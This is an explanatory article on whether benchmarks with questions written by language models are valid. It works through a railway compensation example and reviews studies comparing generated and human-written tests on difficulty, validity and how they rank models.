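# Validity of benchmarks whose questions are written by a language model

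## How language models write benchmarks and what makes a benchmark valid

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks resemble school exams. GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy. An item is a question with its answer key (the answer that counts as correct) and any answer options. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right, and people mainly want the score as evidence of what the model can do. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file a tax return or teach a child.

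For a long time, benchmark items came from subject experts, exam boards or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms. Now a language model, usually called the generator, often writes them. Anthropic researchers had a model write tests of behaviour and safety in 2022, and the practice has since spread widely.

Saving money and time is an obvious reason to have a language model write a benchmark. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), a generator produced 220 candidate questions on personal finance, of which 199 remained after automatic checking, repair and the removal of near-duplicates. This cost $48.67 in model fees and took about two days of running time. *YourBench* (2025), a public tool that turns any collection of documents into a test, imitated seven subjects of MMLU for under $15.

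Builders also need new tests more often than they used to. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest anyone has reached and so close together that the differences could be noise. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Even among those less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated. It is unclear whether generated tests last longer. The fully synthetic benchmarks in the sample showed little saturation, but they were recent, and benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

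Some subjects have no exam. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) lists scarce expert-written material among the reasons to generate items, and a company that wants to test a chatbot on its own manuals has the same problem.

### One item from start to finish

Suppose a regional railway wants to know which chatbot would best answer passengers' questions about late trains. The builder of the test starts with seed data, the human-made material that the generator works from. Here the seed data is the railway's compensation leaflet, which includes a rule that passengers who arrive at least 60 minutes late can claim half the price of a single journey. If the leaflet doesn't cover missed connections, the benchmark probably won't either, however many items the generator writes. That is a failure of coverage, the share of the intended subject, situations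 and phrasings that the items represent. Other builders use hand-written example items as seeds. *SIN-Bench* (2026), a test of reading long scientific papers, does this and then reuses approved items as new examples, so a gap in the first batch can carry over into later ones.

The builder then writes the prompt, which instructs the generator. In the railway example, the builder asks for multiple-choice questions of medium difficulty, each with a quotation from the leaflet that supports the answer. These instructions shape the benchmark before any item is written. The items will differ in form from passengers' questions, which are not multiple-choice. The prompt also excludes cases where the best reply would be another question, such as what kind of ticket the passenger has, because the leaflet alone must settle every answer.

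The generator then writes: "A passenger with a €40 ticket arrives 75 minutes late. What compensation can the passenger claim?" The options are €10, €20, €40 and nothing, and the key is €20. The question doesn't say whether the ticket is a single or a return. If it is a return, the single journey cost €20 and the right answer is €10. The generator can also produce a key that is plainly wrong. Unrealistic wording is harder to notice. A real passenger might type "over an hour late AGAIN do i get anything back". Style leakage occurs when the generator's habits of wording and structure appear in a test that was supposed to contain human language. If the railway later includes the generator among the chatbots it compares, the generator may also have an advantage on its own questions, which is known as self-bias.

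The next step is filtering, the automatic removal of items that fail a check. *YourBench* compares each quotation with the source text, drops items whose quotations match too poorly, and then removes questions that nearly repeat one another. The railway item passes because its quotation is genuine and its fault is not in the quotation. Some filters favour items with certain faults. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, discards any multiple-choice question that two strong models both answer correctly, to remove questions that models can answer from memory. The aim is sensible, but an item with a wrong answer key tends to survive, because models that know the right answer are marked wrong.

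In manual verification, people read the items. A checker who has the leaflet notices the return-ticket problem and changes "a €40 ticket" to "a €40 single ticket". This stage can reject most candidates. *SkillGenBench* (2026), which contains generated tasks for AI agents, inspected 678 candidates by hand and kept 187. Checkers can still overlook a fault in a fluent question. They also have difficulty noticing missed connections, because they see only the items that were generated.

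The last step is scoring. A program scores multiple-choice answers by comparing the chosen letter with the key, but a program that checks free answers for "€20" may reject "twenty euros". Builders therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, which will accept both but can have biases. Grading faults take a lot of work to find, as Truong, Tu and colleagues note in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), because a reviewer has to read the models' replies as well as the question and the key.

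### Valid items and valid conclusions

The repaired railway item is valid in the narrow sense that it is well formed, its key is correct, and it tests what the builder wants it to test. Items fail this standard when their wording is ambiguous or their key is wrong. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) adds that items also fail when they reward something outside the intended skill, such as coping with an odd format.

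A small share of invalid questions can greatly change how models rank on a benchmark. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before other researchers corrected the benchmark, and second from the top afterwards. They put the share of invalid questions at about 5% in their introduction, but 88 of the 997 questions in their experiment, nearly 9%, are annotated as invalid. When strong models all score close to full marks, a few dozen invalid questions can account for most of the difference between their scores.

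Suppose the railway has 200 flawless items, and chatbot A gets 190 right while chatbot B gets 170. The railway could still be wrong to conclude that A will serve passengers better, because every item states the delay, the price and the type of ticket, and passengers often leave one of these out. If B asks for the missing fact while A guesses, B is the better choice, and checking the items one by one would not reveal this.

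The term construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers have long had to measure things, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. For language models, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest. Validity therefore depends on the claim as much as on the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The results are reasonable evidence that the model can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert, which would also take common sense and adaptability.

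The railway example has a real counterpart in medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested three models from 2024 on ten written medical scenarios. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The study also gave the same scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Participants who used one of these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information.

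Licensing-exam questions on the same conditions did not predict these results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Replacing the participants with language models that played patients did not help much either. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the human results. Newer models may be better at getting users to mention a missing symptom, but exam questions that state every symptom would not measure this.

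Some validity problems can be found by examining a benchmark's own items. One part of bAbI, an older benchmark, contains short deduction puzzles, such as "Sheep are afraid of mice. Jessica is a sheep. What is Jessica afraid of?" The puzzles are sound, but when *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) grouped 1,000 of these items by which models passed them, the groups largely followed the animal in the answer. Part of the score apparently reflects how readily a model names a particular animal, such as a wolf, as the thing to fear.

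### How often benchmarks meet the standard

*Measuring what Matters* is the largest check of this kind. It searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts read and coded the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. By its standard, a benchmark builder must justify each of four successive steps: naming a phenomenon, picking a task to represent it, scoring the task with a metric, and making a claim about the phenomenon. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

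Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. That is a loose count, since it includes papers whose builders merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Language models wrote at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks.

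The reviewers also recommend choosing items that together represent the whole range of the task. Their example is a benchmark that borrows from the AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score predicts little about arithmetic with larger numbers. If a language model based new questions on AIME problems, those questions would presumably use easy numbers too.

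These percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that were each coded by two experts, agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything after 2024. Practice does not seem to have settled since then. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

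Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, and ask for a better argument only when people use it to measure logical reasoning. Yet the benchmark contains dozens of faulty items. A benchmark can therefore have either kind of validity without the other, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

### Rank correlation and discrimination

Builders often defend a generated benchmark by showing that it ranks models in the same order as a trusted one. Rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). For example, if the trusted test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and the generated test ranks them B, A, C, D, E, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.9.

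- Kendall's tau counts pairs. Five models make ten pairs, and the tests agree on nine and disagree on one, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.
- Spearman's rho uses the distance each model has moved. With n models and moves d, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). A and B have each moved one place, so the squares add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

The gap between rho and tau depends on how the rankings differ. If the generated test instead moves E from last place to first and leaves the others in order, tau is 0.2 and rho is 0. In practice, rho is usually higher. *D-GEN* (2025) compares MMLU with a version in which a model wrote the wrong options, and reports a rho of 0.99 and a tau of 0.94 for the same rankings. A rho from one paper is therefore not comparable with a tau from another.

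Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, ran 11 models on 15 established tests and computed each test's average tau with the others in its field. The averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.79, so a tau of 0.75 between a generated test and an established one is about as high as could be expected. But rank correlation ignores the scores themselves, so it is still 1 if every model scores exactly 20 points lower on the new test. A high correlation is also weak evidence that two tests measure the same thing, since quite different tests can agree simply because larger models do better on both. Kearns finds that model size predicts results so strongly that supposed measures of separate abilities often turn out to be proxies for size.

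An item's discrimination is the correlation, again from −1 to 1, between success on that item and the score on the rest of the test. Suppose six models score 90, 80, 70, 40, 30 and 20 on the rest. If only the top three pass the item, its discrimination is 0.95. If only the models with 70, 40 and 30 pass it, the value is −0.32, and someone should check the answer key. *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark, counts 0.30 and above as good and below 0.10 as poor.

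A negative correlation between an item and the rest of the test is a reason to inspect the item, but it doesn't prove the item is faulty. Truong and colleagues show that sound items can correlate negatively when they draw on different skills. A high correlation proves less than it seems to, because each item is compared only with other items in the same test. If every item shares a fault, such as phrasing peculiar to the generator, models that cope well with the phrasing will tend to pass all of them, and each item will appear to separate stronger models from weaker ones very well.

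## Validity, difficulty and rankings of generated tests against human-written ones

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasovic (2025) examined what is lost when a language model writes a test instead of people. They had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo (April 2024 version) recreate two reading tests, CondaQA and DROP, which crowdworkers had originally written under careful supervision.

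CondaQA tests whether a reader understands negation. One of its passages states that adult manatees lack incisors, canines and premolars, and a crowdworker's question asks whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee. The answer is no. Crowdworkers also rewrote each passage in three ways. A paraphrase edit drops the negating word but keeps the meaning, so the answer stays the same. A scope edit changes what the negation applies to, for example by stating that adults lack only incisors and canines. An affirmative edit removes the negation, for example by stating that adults have premolars. In both of these examples, the answer changes to yes.

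DROP tests reasoning about quantities. One passage lists auction prices for paintings by Basquiat, and the question is how many more dollars one painting sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008 ($14,600,000 − $13,522,500 = $1,077,500). Experts later wrote compositional edits for part of DROP, which add steps to the question. The edited version of this question is how much more a painting sold for in 2016 than those two combined.

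### Getting valid questions from the generator

Gill and colleagues first gave GPT-4-Turbo the same instructions as the crowdworkers. After each change to the prompt, one of them judged a sample of 16 questions against the rules of the original test. A CondaQA question had to be about something that follows from the negated statement, and a DROP question had to require reasoning with quantities rather than just looking up the answer in the passage.

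Used as prompts for CondaQA, the human instructions produced only 3 valid questions in the first 16, and a shorter version produced 4. The human instructions worked better for DROP, producing 10 valid questions out of 16, while the first prompt that the researchers wrote from scratch produced 4.

To get more valid questions, the researchers had the model write more than they meant to keep and then used separate checks to discard those that broke a particular rule, such as CondaQA questions that ignored the negation. This raised the number of valid CondaQA questions from 6 to 11, and a filter against questions that merely restated the negation raised it to 13. Adding examples of different kinds of reasoning to the prompt raised the DROP count from 7 to 12 but cut the CondaQA count from 13 to 6, so the researchers removed the examples. On DROP, a last filter removed questions that needed outside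 knowledge, and all 16 questions in the next sample were valid.

Validity was lower in a larger sample. Of 115 DROP questions from the same prompt, 88.7% were valid, and on CondaQA the figure fell from 81.2% of 16 questions to 72.8% of 114. Sixteen valid questions out of 16 is weak evidence, because a prompt with 88.7% validity would produce that result about 15% of the time. Choosing the prompt with the best small sample also favours prompts that were lucky. Validity fell most for DROP's compositional edits, from 81.2% to 65.0%. Simple edits remained mostly valid in the larger sample, at 96.5% for paraphrase edits and 98.2% for affirmative edits. Scope edits reached 88.6%, but only after ten versions of the prompt, the first of which produced no valid edits.

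The model could have memorized the human questions, since both tests are public. To check, the researchers compared 50 generated questions from each test with the human questions on the same passages. They found no paraphrases in CondaQA and nine in DROP. Some overlap in DROP would be hard to avoid, because some of its passages have as many as 70 human questions.

### What reviewers preferred

Gill and colleagues then paid 16 language-technology researchers and doctoral students a total of $256 to compare generated material with the originals. The reviewers imagined they were designing the test, read its rules, and chose the question or edit that better followed those rules.

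The reviewers slightly preferred the generated questions. On CondaQA they chose the generated question in 35.5% of pairs and the human one in 32.3%, and called the rest ties. On DROP they chose the generated question in 25.0% of pairs and the human one in 18.8%, with more than half tied. The gap widened when only generated questions that both the reviewer and the author considered valid were included, to 53.3% against 20.0% on CondaQA and 31.8% against 4.5% on DROP. But for compositional edits, the reviewers preferred the human versions by 34.4% to 18.8%.

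Reviewers accepted 58.1% of the human CondaQA questions and 64.5% of the generated ones. Gill and colleagues think this is because the generated material is simpler and follows the instructions more closely, while crowdworkers interpreted the instructions in slightly different ways and added their own flourishes. Reviewers who have only the instructions to go by will mark such questions down. The comparison therefore favors questions that follow the instructions, and gives little evidence of how well a question exposes a weak reader.

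This comparison also casts doubt on the validity figures. The percentages imply that the author accepted 24 of the 31 generated CondaQA questions compared here and the reviewers accepted 20, but they had only 15 accepted questions in common. They gave the same verdict on 17 of the 31, about what would be expected if they had chosen their 24 and 20 at random. The 72.8% for CondaQA is one careful person's judgement, and another could have reached a similar percentage by accepting rather different questions.

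### Valid questions that were too easy

To compare difficulty, the researchers kept only generated items that the author had judged valid. To get reliable answer keys, they collected 1,242 answers from 59 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting paid participants, at a cost of $1,744. Three people answered each question, and the researchers kept the question if at least two of them agreed. This left 66 DROP questions and 59 CondaQA questions with their original passages. Of the 59 CondaQA questions, 44 also had usable answers for all three edited passages.

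CondaQA's simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Most answers are "yes", "no" or "don't know", so a model can get many right by guessing. Bundle consistency is stricter, because a model passes a bundle only if it answers the same question correctly for the original passage and all three edits. A model that always answers "no" gets the manatee question right for the original and the paraphrase, but fails the bundle. A model with an independent 80% chance of being right on each passage would pass only 41% of bundles (0.8⁴). People pass 81.6% of the original bundles.

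DROP uses token F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "Kevin Smith" and the model answers "Smith", the F1 is 0.67 because the answer contains no wrong words but only half the right ones. Numeric answers get either full credit or none.

The table gives each model's score on the human-written items, followed by its score on the generated ones.

| Model | CondaQA accuracy (%) | CondaQA bundle consistency (%) | DROP token F1 |
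|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 |

Most scores were higher on the generated tests than on the human-written ones, and on DROP they were 17 to 24 points higher. The clearest exception is Llama, which passed far fewer generated bundles than human ones. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions but gained less accuracy on CondaQA than three of the other four models, so self-bias can't be the main reason for the higher scores.

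A generated question can satisfy the rules and still be easy, as two questions about an American football game show. The human-written question is "How many more yards was the last touchdown than the first?" To answer it, a reader has to find the touchdowns in a long report, put them in order and subtract. The generated question is how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored in total. This counts as reasoning about quantities, but the report describes Smith's last touchdown as his second of the game, which nearly states the answer.

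The rise on DROP probably exaggerates the difference. Gill and colleagues took their human questions from the part of DROP that has compositional edits, and these questions were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them, but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from DROP as a whole and 84.8 on the generated questions. So the generated questions were much easier than the human questions experts had chosen to edit, which were about the same passages, but perhaps about as hard as an ordinary DROP question. The researchers considered whether the human sample was hard because it contained many numerical answers, but rejected this explanation because the generated questions had even more of them.

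The screening on Prolific may also have made the generated set easier. It removed questions on which people disagreed, some of which were presumably difficult rather than faulty, and the human-written questions were not screened this way. However, models may have seen the human-written questions in training, which would make those questions look easier than they are. CondaQA gives the better evidence, because scores on its small human-written sample were close to those on the full set. Accuracy on CondaQA rose by 0.4 to 14.3 points.

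Gill and colleagues point out that asking for harder questions isn't a simple remedy. Someone would have to write a new prompt, have people validate the results, pay three or more people to answer each question, test the models, and repeat all this until the difficulty matched that of the human-written questions. They also suspect that the step-by-step prompts and checks that made the questions valid may have helped make them easy.

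The ranking of the models also changed. By accuracy on CondaQA, GPT-4o rose from last on the human-written questions to first on the generated ones, and Llama fell from first to third. Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings is −0.3. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

The change in CondaQA rankings between the human and generated versions may have little to do with who wrote the questions. With 59 questions, a single answer is worth 1.7 points, and all five models scored within about 11 points of each other on the human version. The researchers also ran CondaQA a second time, giving each passage its own chat instead of putting related passages in the same one. In the second run, GPT-4o moved from last place to second on the same human questions, and Qwen moved from last to first on the same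 generated questions. On DROP, the five models finished in the same order on both versions (a rank correlation of 1), even though the generated version was much easier. With only five models, neither ranking result should carry much weight.

### Tests that reproduce the ranking

Builders of generation tools report much better agreement. *YourBench* generated its imitation of seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages per subject, and its headline result is a rank correlation of 1.00 between the original scores and the new ones. The generated questions were harder than MMLU's, whereas those imitating CondaQA and DROP were easier than the originals. The difference in difficulty presumably depends on the source documents, the prompt and the test being imitated. Models may also have learned some of MMLU's questions in training.

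The comparison involved eight models, but the correlation of 1.00 is based on seven data points, described as mean model performance. It isn't clear what the points represent, since eight models should give eight averages and there were seven subjects. If they represent models, a perfect match is very unlikely to be chance, because seven models can be ranked in 5,040 different orders. It might still have been easy to achieve, though. Elsewhere the project used models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, and if the models in this comparison were anywhere near as varied, almost any sensible test would rank them in the same order.

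The agreement is much weaker in individual subjects. Across the 56 pairs of scores from eight models and seven subjects, the rank correlation is only 0.30. This may partly reflect subjects that are hard in one test and easy in the other, which would not affect the order of the models within a subject. But people use *YourBench* to build a test for one field from their own documents, so agreement within a single subject matters most to them, and the perfect correlation of the averages doesn't measure it.

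*YourBench* also reports that about 85% of its questions are valid. Twenty trained annotators rated a sample of 2,000 questions for clarity, sense and whether the source text supported the answer. Each question received three ratings and counted as valid if a majority approved it. The share of valid questions varied by generator, with o3-mini reaching 96%. But the sampled questions were about news, legal documents and other texts published after March 2025, so the 85% figure does not apply to the MMLU-style questions whose scores produced the correlation.

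Majurski and Matuszek (2025) made a larger comparison in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. Their method splits a document into sections and has a language model list the topics in each section, then write one question per topic with the answer and a justification. To test the method, they sampled 100 passages from each of 12 existing collections of human-written questions about passages, and generated new questions about the same passages. They compared 13 models, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, o4-mini and a Qwen model with 235 billion.

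The rank correlation between the generated and human tests was 0.91 with multiple-choice questions from a mixture of five generators, but 0.61 with open-ended questions. The paper states that its findings hold for both formats, but this is a large drop for anyone who wants to rank models.

The choice of generator mattered at least as much. Multiple-choice tests written by Llama 4 Maverick reached 0.92, while those written by the smallest Llama model reached only 0.25. GPT-4.1-mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%. Scores on its test had a correlation of only 0.28 with scores on the human-written test, yet the rank correlation was still 0.75. Nobody could have told from the rank correlation alone that the test was too easy to be of much use.

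These generators wrote questions that were longer and easier. They added details to make clear what a question was about, and those details seem to have helped models find the answer. In CondaQA, the generated questions were also easier, but they were shorter than the human-written ones, averaging 18 words against 27. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, because extra words can either give a model a clue or add a condition it has to track.

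Many of the human-written questions made no sense without their passage, so Majurski and Matuszek had a language model rewrite them and supply wrong options where they had none. For example, "What day was the game played on?" became a question about the date of Super Bowl 50 at Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California. The rewriting was necessary for a fair test of knowledge, but it also made the human-written questions more like the generated ones, which may account for some of the agreement.

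Majurski and Matuszek removed this problem in a further experiment, where they generated questions from open textbooks and compared the results with those on six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The rank correlation was 0.83. They also read 120 of the questions and found 111 fully correct. One faulty question asks about the protective film on stainless steel. Its answer key, chromium oxide, is chemically correct, but they marked it wrong because the textbook mentions only "an oxide layer". The question also asks what "the text" describes, which a model cannot determine without seeing the text.

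### How the distance between models affects the ranking

A flawed test can easily leave rankings unchanged if the models' scores are far apart. The table below shows two groups of five models, one with widely spaced scores on a human-written test and one with closely spaced scores. The generated test shifts the scores in each group by −3, +1, 0, +4 and −1 points. Shifts like these could arise if the generator's phrasing suits some models better than others.

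| Model | Shift | Widely spaced: human → generated | Closely spaced: human → generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 90 → 87 | 84 → 81 |
| B | +1 | 75 → 76 | 83 → 84 |
| C | 0 | 60 → 60 | 82 → 82 |
| D | +4 | 45 → 49 | 81 → 85 |
| E | −1 | 30 → 29 | 80 → 79 |

The widely spaced models stay in order, so their rank correlation is 1. Among the closely spaced models, D moves from fourth place to first and A from first to fourth, and the rank correlation drops to 0.1, even though the generated test is equally inaccurate for both groups. A builder who validated the test on the first group would report a perfect rank correlation, but a customer using it to choose within the second group would pick the wrong model.

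Chance adds to the problem when a test is short. Suppose one model can answer 80% of questions of a certain kind and another 75%. On a test of 59 questions, the size of the generated CondaQA set, the weaker model will score higher about one time in four, assuming the two models' errors are independent. If the models can answer 90% and 60%, this will happen less than once in 10,000 tests. Adding questions would reduce the role of chance but not the shifts caused by the way the generator writes.

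A generated test can probably show whether a small, cheap model is much worse than an expensive one. It is less reliable for choosing between the three best models, and the comparisons people care about are often that close. Majurski and Matuszek consider their method unsuitable for frontier models.

Even when a high correlation between a generated test and the human test it imitates holds up, it may reflect little more than the general advantage of larger models. In one case study, Majurski and Matuszek generated tests from two academic papers, one about robotic prosthetic hands and the other about AI benchmarks whose questions have leaked into training data. The two tests have no subject in common, but their rank correlation was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.97 for open-ended ones. The multiple-choice figure is the same as the one between generated and human questions about the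 same passages, so a correlation that high does not show that two tests measure the same knowledge.

A builder could make a stronger case by checking whether the generated test detects differences between models of similar ability, or between models with known, different strengths. A generated chemistry test that identified a model known to be good at chemistry and mediocre elsewhere would be more convincing than one that ranked 13 models by size.

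### Tests taken by people

Researchers can also check generated questions by giving them to people, who are available in much larger numbers than language models. Pupils from one school year also vary much less in ability than small and large models do. People don't share the generator's habits, so their results can reveal questions that are faulty, too easy or too hard, but can't show whether the phrasing gives some language models an advantage.

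In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions in Polish for the fourth-grade version of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. They corrected small errors and removed repeated questions, but otherwise used what the model produced. The study is therefore a good test of nearly raw output, though from a 2024 model.

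Experienced teachers first rated a batch of these questions without testing them on anyone. In mathematics, when the prompt included five real TIMSS questions as examples, the teachers rated 95% of the generated questions as correct and 94% as clear, compared with 94% and 86% for real TIMSS questions. With no examples in the prompt, 85% were rated correct. Across both subjects, however, the teachers found the generated questions less suitable for a test and less attractive than the real ones. They also disagreed about suitability, especially in science, where agreement was only 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

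The researchers then mixed generated and real questions in a test for pupils at 36 schools in southern Poland, and analysed the answers of 1,201 pupils. They estimated each pupil's ability separately from each kind of question, allowing for the noise in a short test. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science. This is better evidence than a similar figure for 13 language models, because it comes from many more test-takers with a narrower range of ability. Muszyński and colleagues conclude that both kinds of question measure essentially the same thing. A statistical model with two separate abilities fitted the answers better than one with a single ability, but they regard the difference as negligible and suspect that a few bad questions caused it.

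A few of the generated questions, but none of the real TIMSS ones, had negative discrimination, meaning that abler pupils were less likely to get them right. Every pupil got one generated science question wrong. The generated multiple-choice mathematics questions were often too easy, while the science questions that required a written answer were often too hard. Some generated questions had no correct option or more than one. A test can evidently contain such questions and still measure roughly the right ability, because the good questions outweigh them. These flaws therefore matter less if only the total score is used than if someone wants to use the individual questions.

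In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, a study of American college courses, Isley, Gilbert and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict using a more selective procedure. They had o3-mini write questions from each course's materials and then judge them under a second prompt. Once 20 questions had passed, a final round of judging removed any whose answer the model disputed and kept the ten hardest. In 71 classes, 1,208 students took these exams. In 20 statistics classes, 478 students answered questions from a practice paper for the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. All the students had taken the same quantitative reasoning test at the start of the semester, which put the two groups on a common scale.

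The analysis describes each question by two numbers. A student of ability θ, where 0 is average, answers correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

Here β is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a student has a 50% probability of answering correctly. The discrimination α measures how steeply that probability rises with ability around that point. It serves the same purpose as the correlation between an item and the rest of the test, but has a different scale and can exceed 1. The average discrimination was 1.3 for the generated questions and 1.2 for the Advanced Placement questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The generated questions were clearly easier, with an average difficulty of −0.45 against 0.35. Students got 60% of them right, compared with 39% of the Advanced Placement questions.

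Isley and colleagues conclude that the generated questions performed about as well as the experts' questions. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which they discuss. They did not assign the exams at random, and only statistics classes took the human-written questions, so differences between subjects could affect the result. A language model also chose which Advanced Placement questions each class received, so nobody had written those exams specifically for the course.

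The comparison is also poorly suited to detecting bad questions. None of the generated questions had low discrimination, compared with 8.3% of the Advanced Placement questions. But the statistical model assumes that discrimination is always positive, so it could not have found negative values like those in the Polish study. It also pulls estimates based on few answers towards the average. Each generated exam went to a class of about 17 students on average, while each Advanced Placement question had roughly 200 answers, so the generated questions would look more uniform than the human-written ones even if they weren't.

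The difference in difficulty is harder to explain away. The prompt asked for exams on which an average student would score around 50%, and the final selection kept only the hardest questions, yet the exams were still easier than that. This matters most for strong students. According to the formula, a student at θ = 1 has an 87% chance of correctly answering a generated question with average values, and a student at θ = 2 has a 96% chance, a gap of 9 points. For an average Advanced Placement question, the chances are 69% and 88%, a gap of 19 points. The generated exams were more informative for most students, but the Advanced Placement questions were more informative above an ability of about 0.75, even though their average discrimination was slightly lower.

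## How the wording of generated questions differs from what people write

A language model usually writes a question with the answer in front of it. The source passage supplies the official terms, conditions and exact figures, and the prompt asks for a question that the passage can answer, so the result tends to be a complete sentence that names its subject precisely. People mostly ask because they haven't seen the passage. They may not know the name of the form they need, or that the rule depends on a detail they haven't mentioned, and they stop typing once they think they have said enough. For example, a railway passenger whose train was late may leave out the price and type of the ticket because nobody has told them that these matter.

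Search offers more opportunity than exams to compare generated questions with those people write, since nobody asks exam questions spontaneously. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for those relevant to a question, and many chatbots pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. Researchers can give the same system real and generated questions and compare the results.

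### A chatbot for students in Warsaw

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, collected both generated questions and questions from students for MiNIonek, a chatbot that helps students with timetables, scholarships and paperwork at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. The researchers also asked students which questions they had recently needed answered, and 89 people gave 322 different questions.

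The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. When one question of each kind was paired at random, the generated question was longer in more than nine out of ten pairs. A typical generated question is "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote "Session end date?" or "Timetable?"

The topics differed too. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the generated ones. The generated questions drew on 165 sources (pages or documents) and the students' questions on only 53. Part of that gap comes from the sizes of the two sets, because Kucia and Gawlik could match only 165 student questions to a source (the repeated 165 is a coincidence). But the students' questions were also much more concentrated, with the three most popular sources accounting for 44.4% of the matched questions,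 compared with 15.1% of the generated ones.

The other 157 student questions (49%) could not be evaluated directly because they needed live or personal information, or were too ambiguous to match to one document. Every generated question is written from a source document, so a generated test doesn't show what the chatbot does when its documents don't contain the answer.

Kucia and Gawlik then compared three configurations by Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right source is among the first five results. Dense search turns the question and each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Hybrid search adds BM25, a formula that scores documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. ChromaDB and Qdrant are the databases that store the documents.

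| Configuration | Hit@5, generated (%) | Hit@5, students (%) | Fall (points) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, dense | 82.0 | 52.7 | 29.3 | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, dense | 84.9 | 54.5 | 30.4 | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, hybrid | 89.6 | 52.7 | 36.9 | 2.70 |

Hybrid search is clearly the best on the generated questions. Kucia and Gawlik's explanation is that BM25 ranks pages higher when they share more words with the question, and a long question written from a page shares many words with it. A query like "Timetable?" gives BM25 only one word to match. A team that relied on the generated test would therefore choose a system eight times slower than the fastest one, without any benefit to students.

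Kucia and Gawlik overstate the evidence when they say that the ranking inverts on the students' questions. The difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is three questions out of 165. The hybrid configuration and ChromaDB also have identical student results on all five retrieval measures in the paper, which might be a copying error. It is safer to conclude that hybrid search showed no benefit for students.

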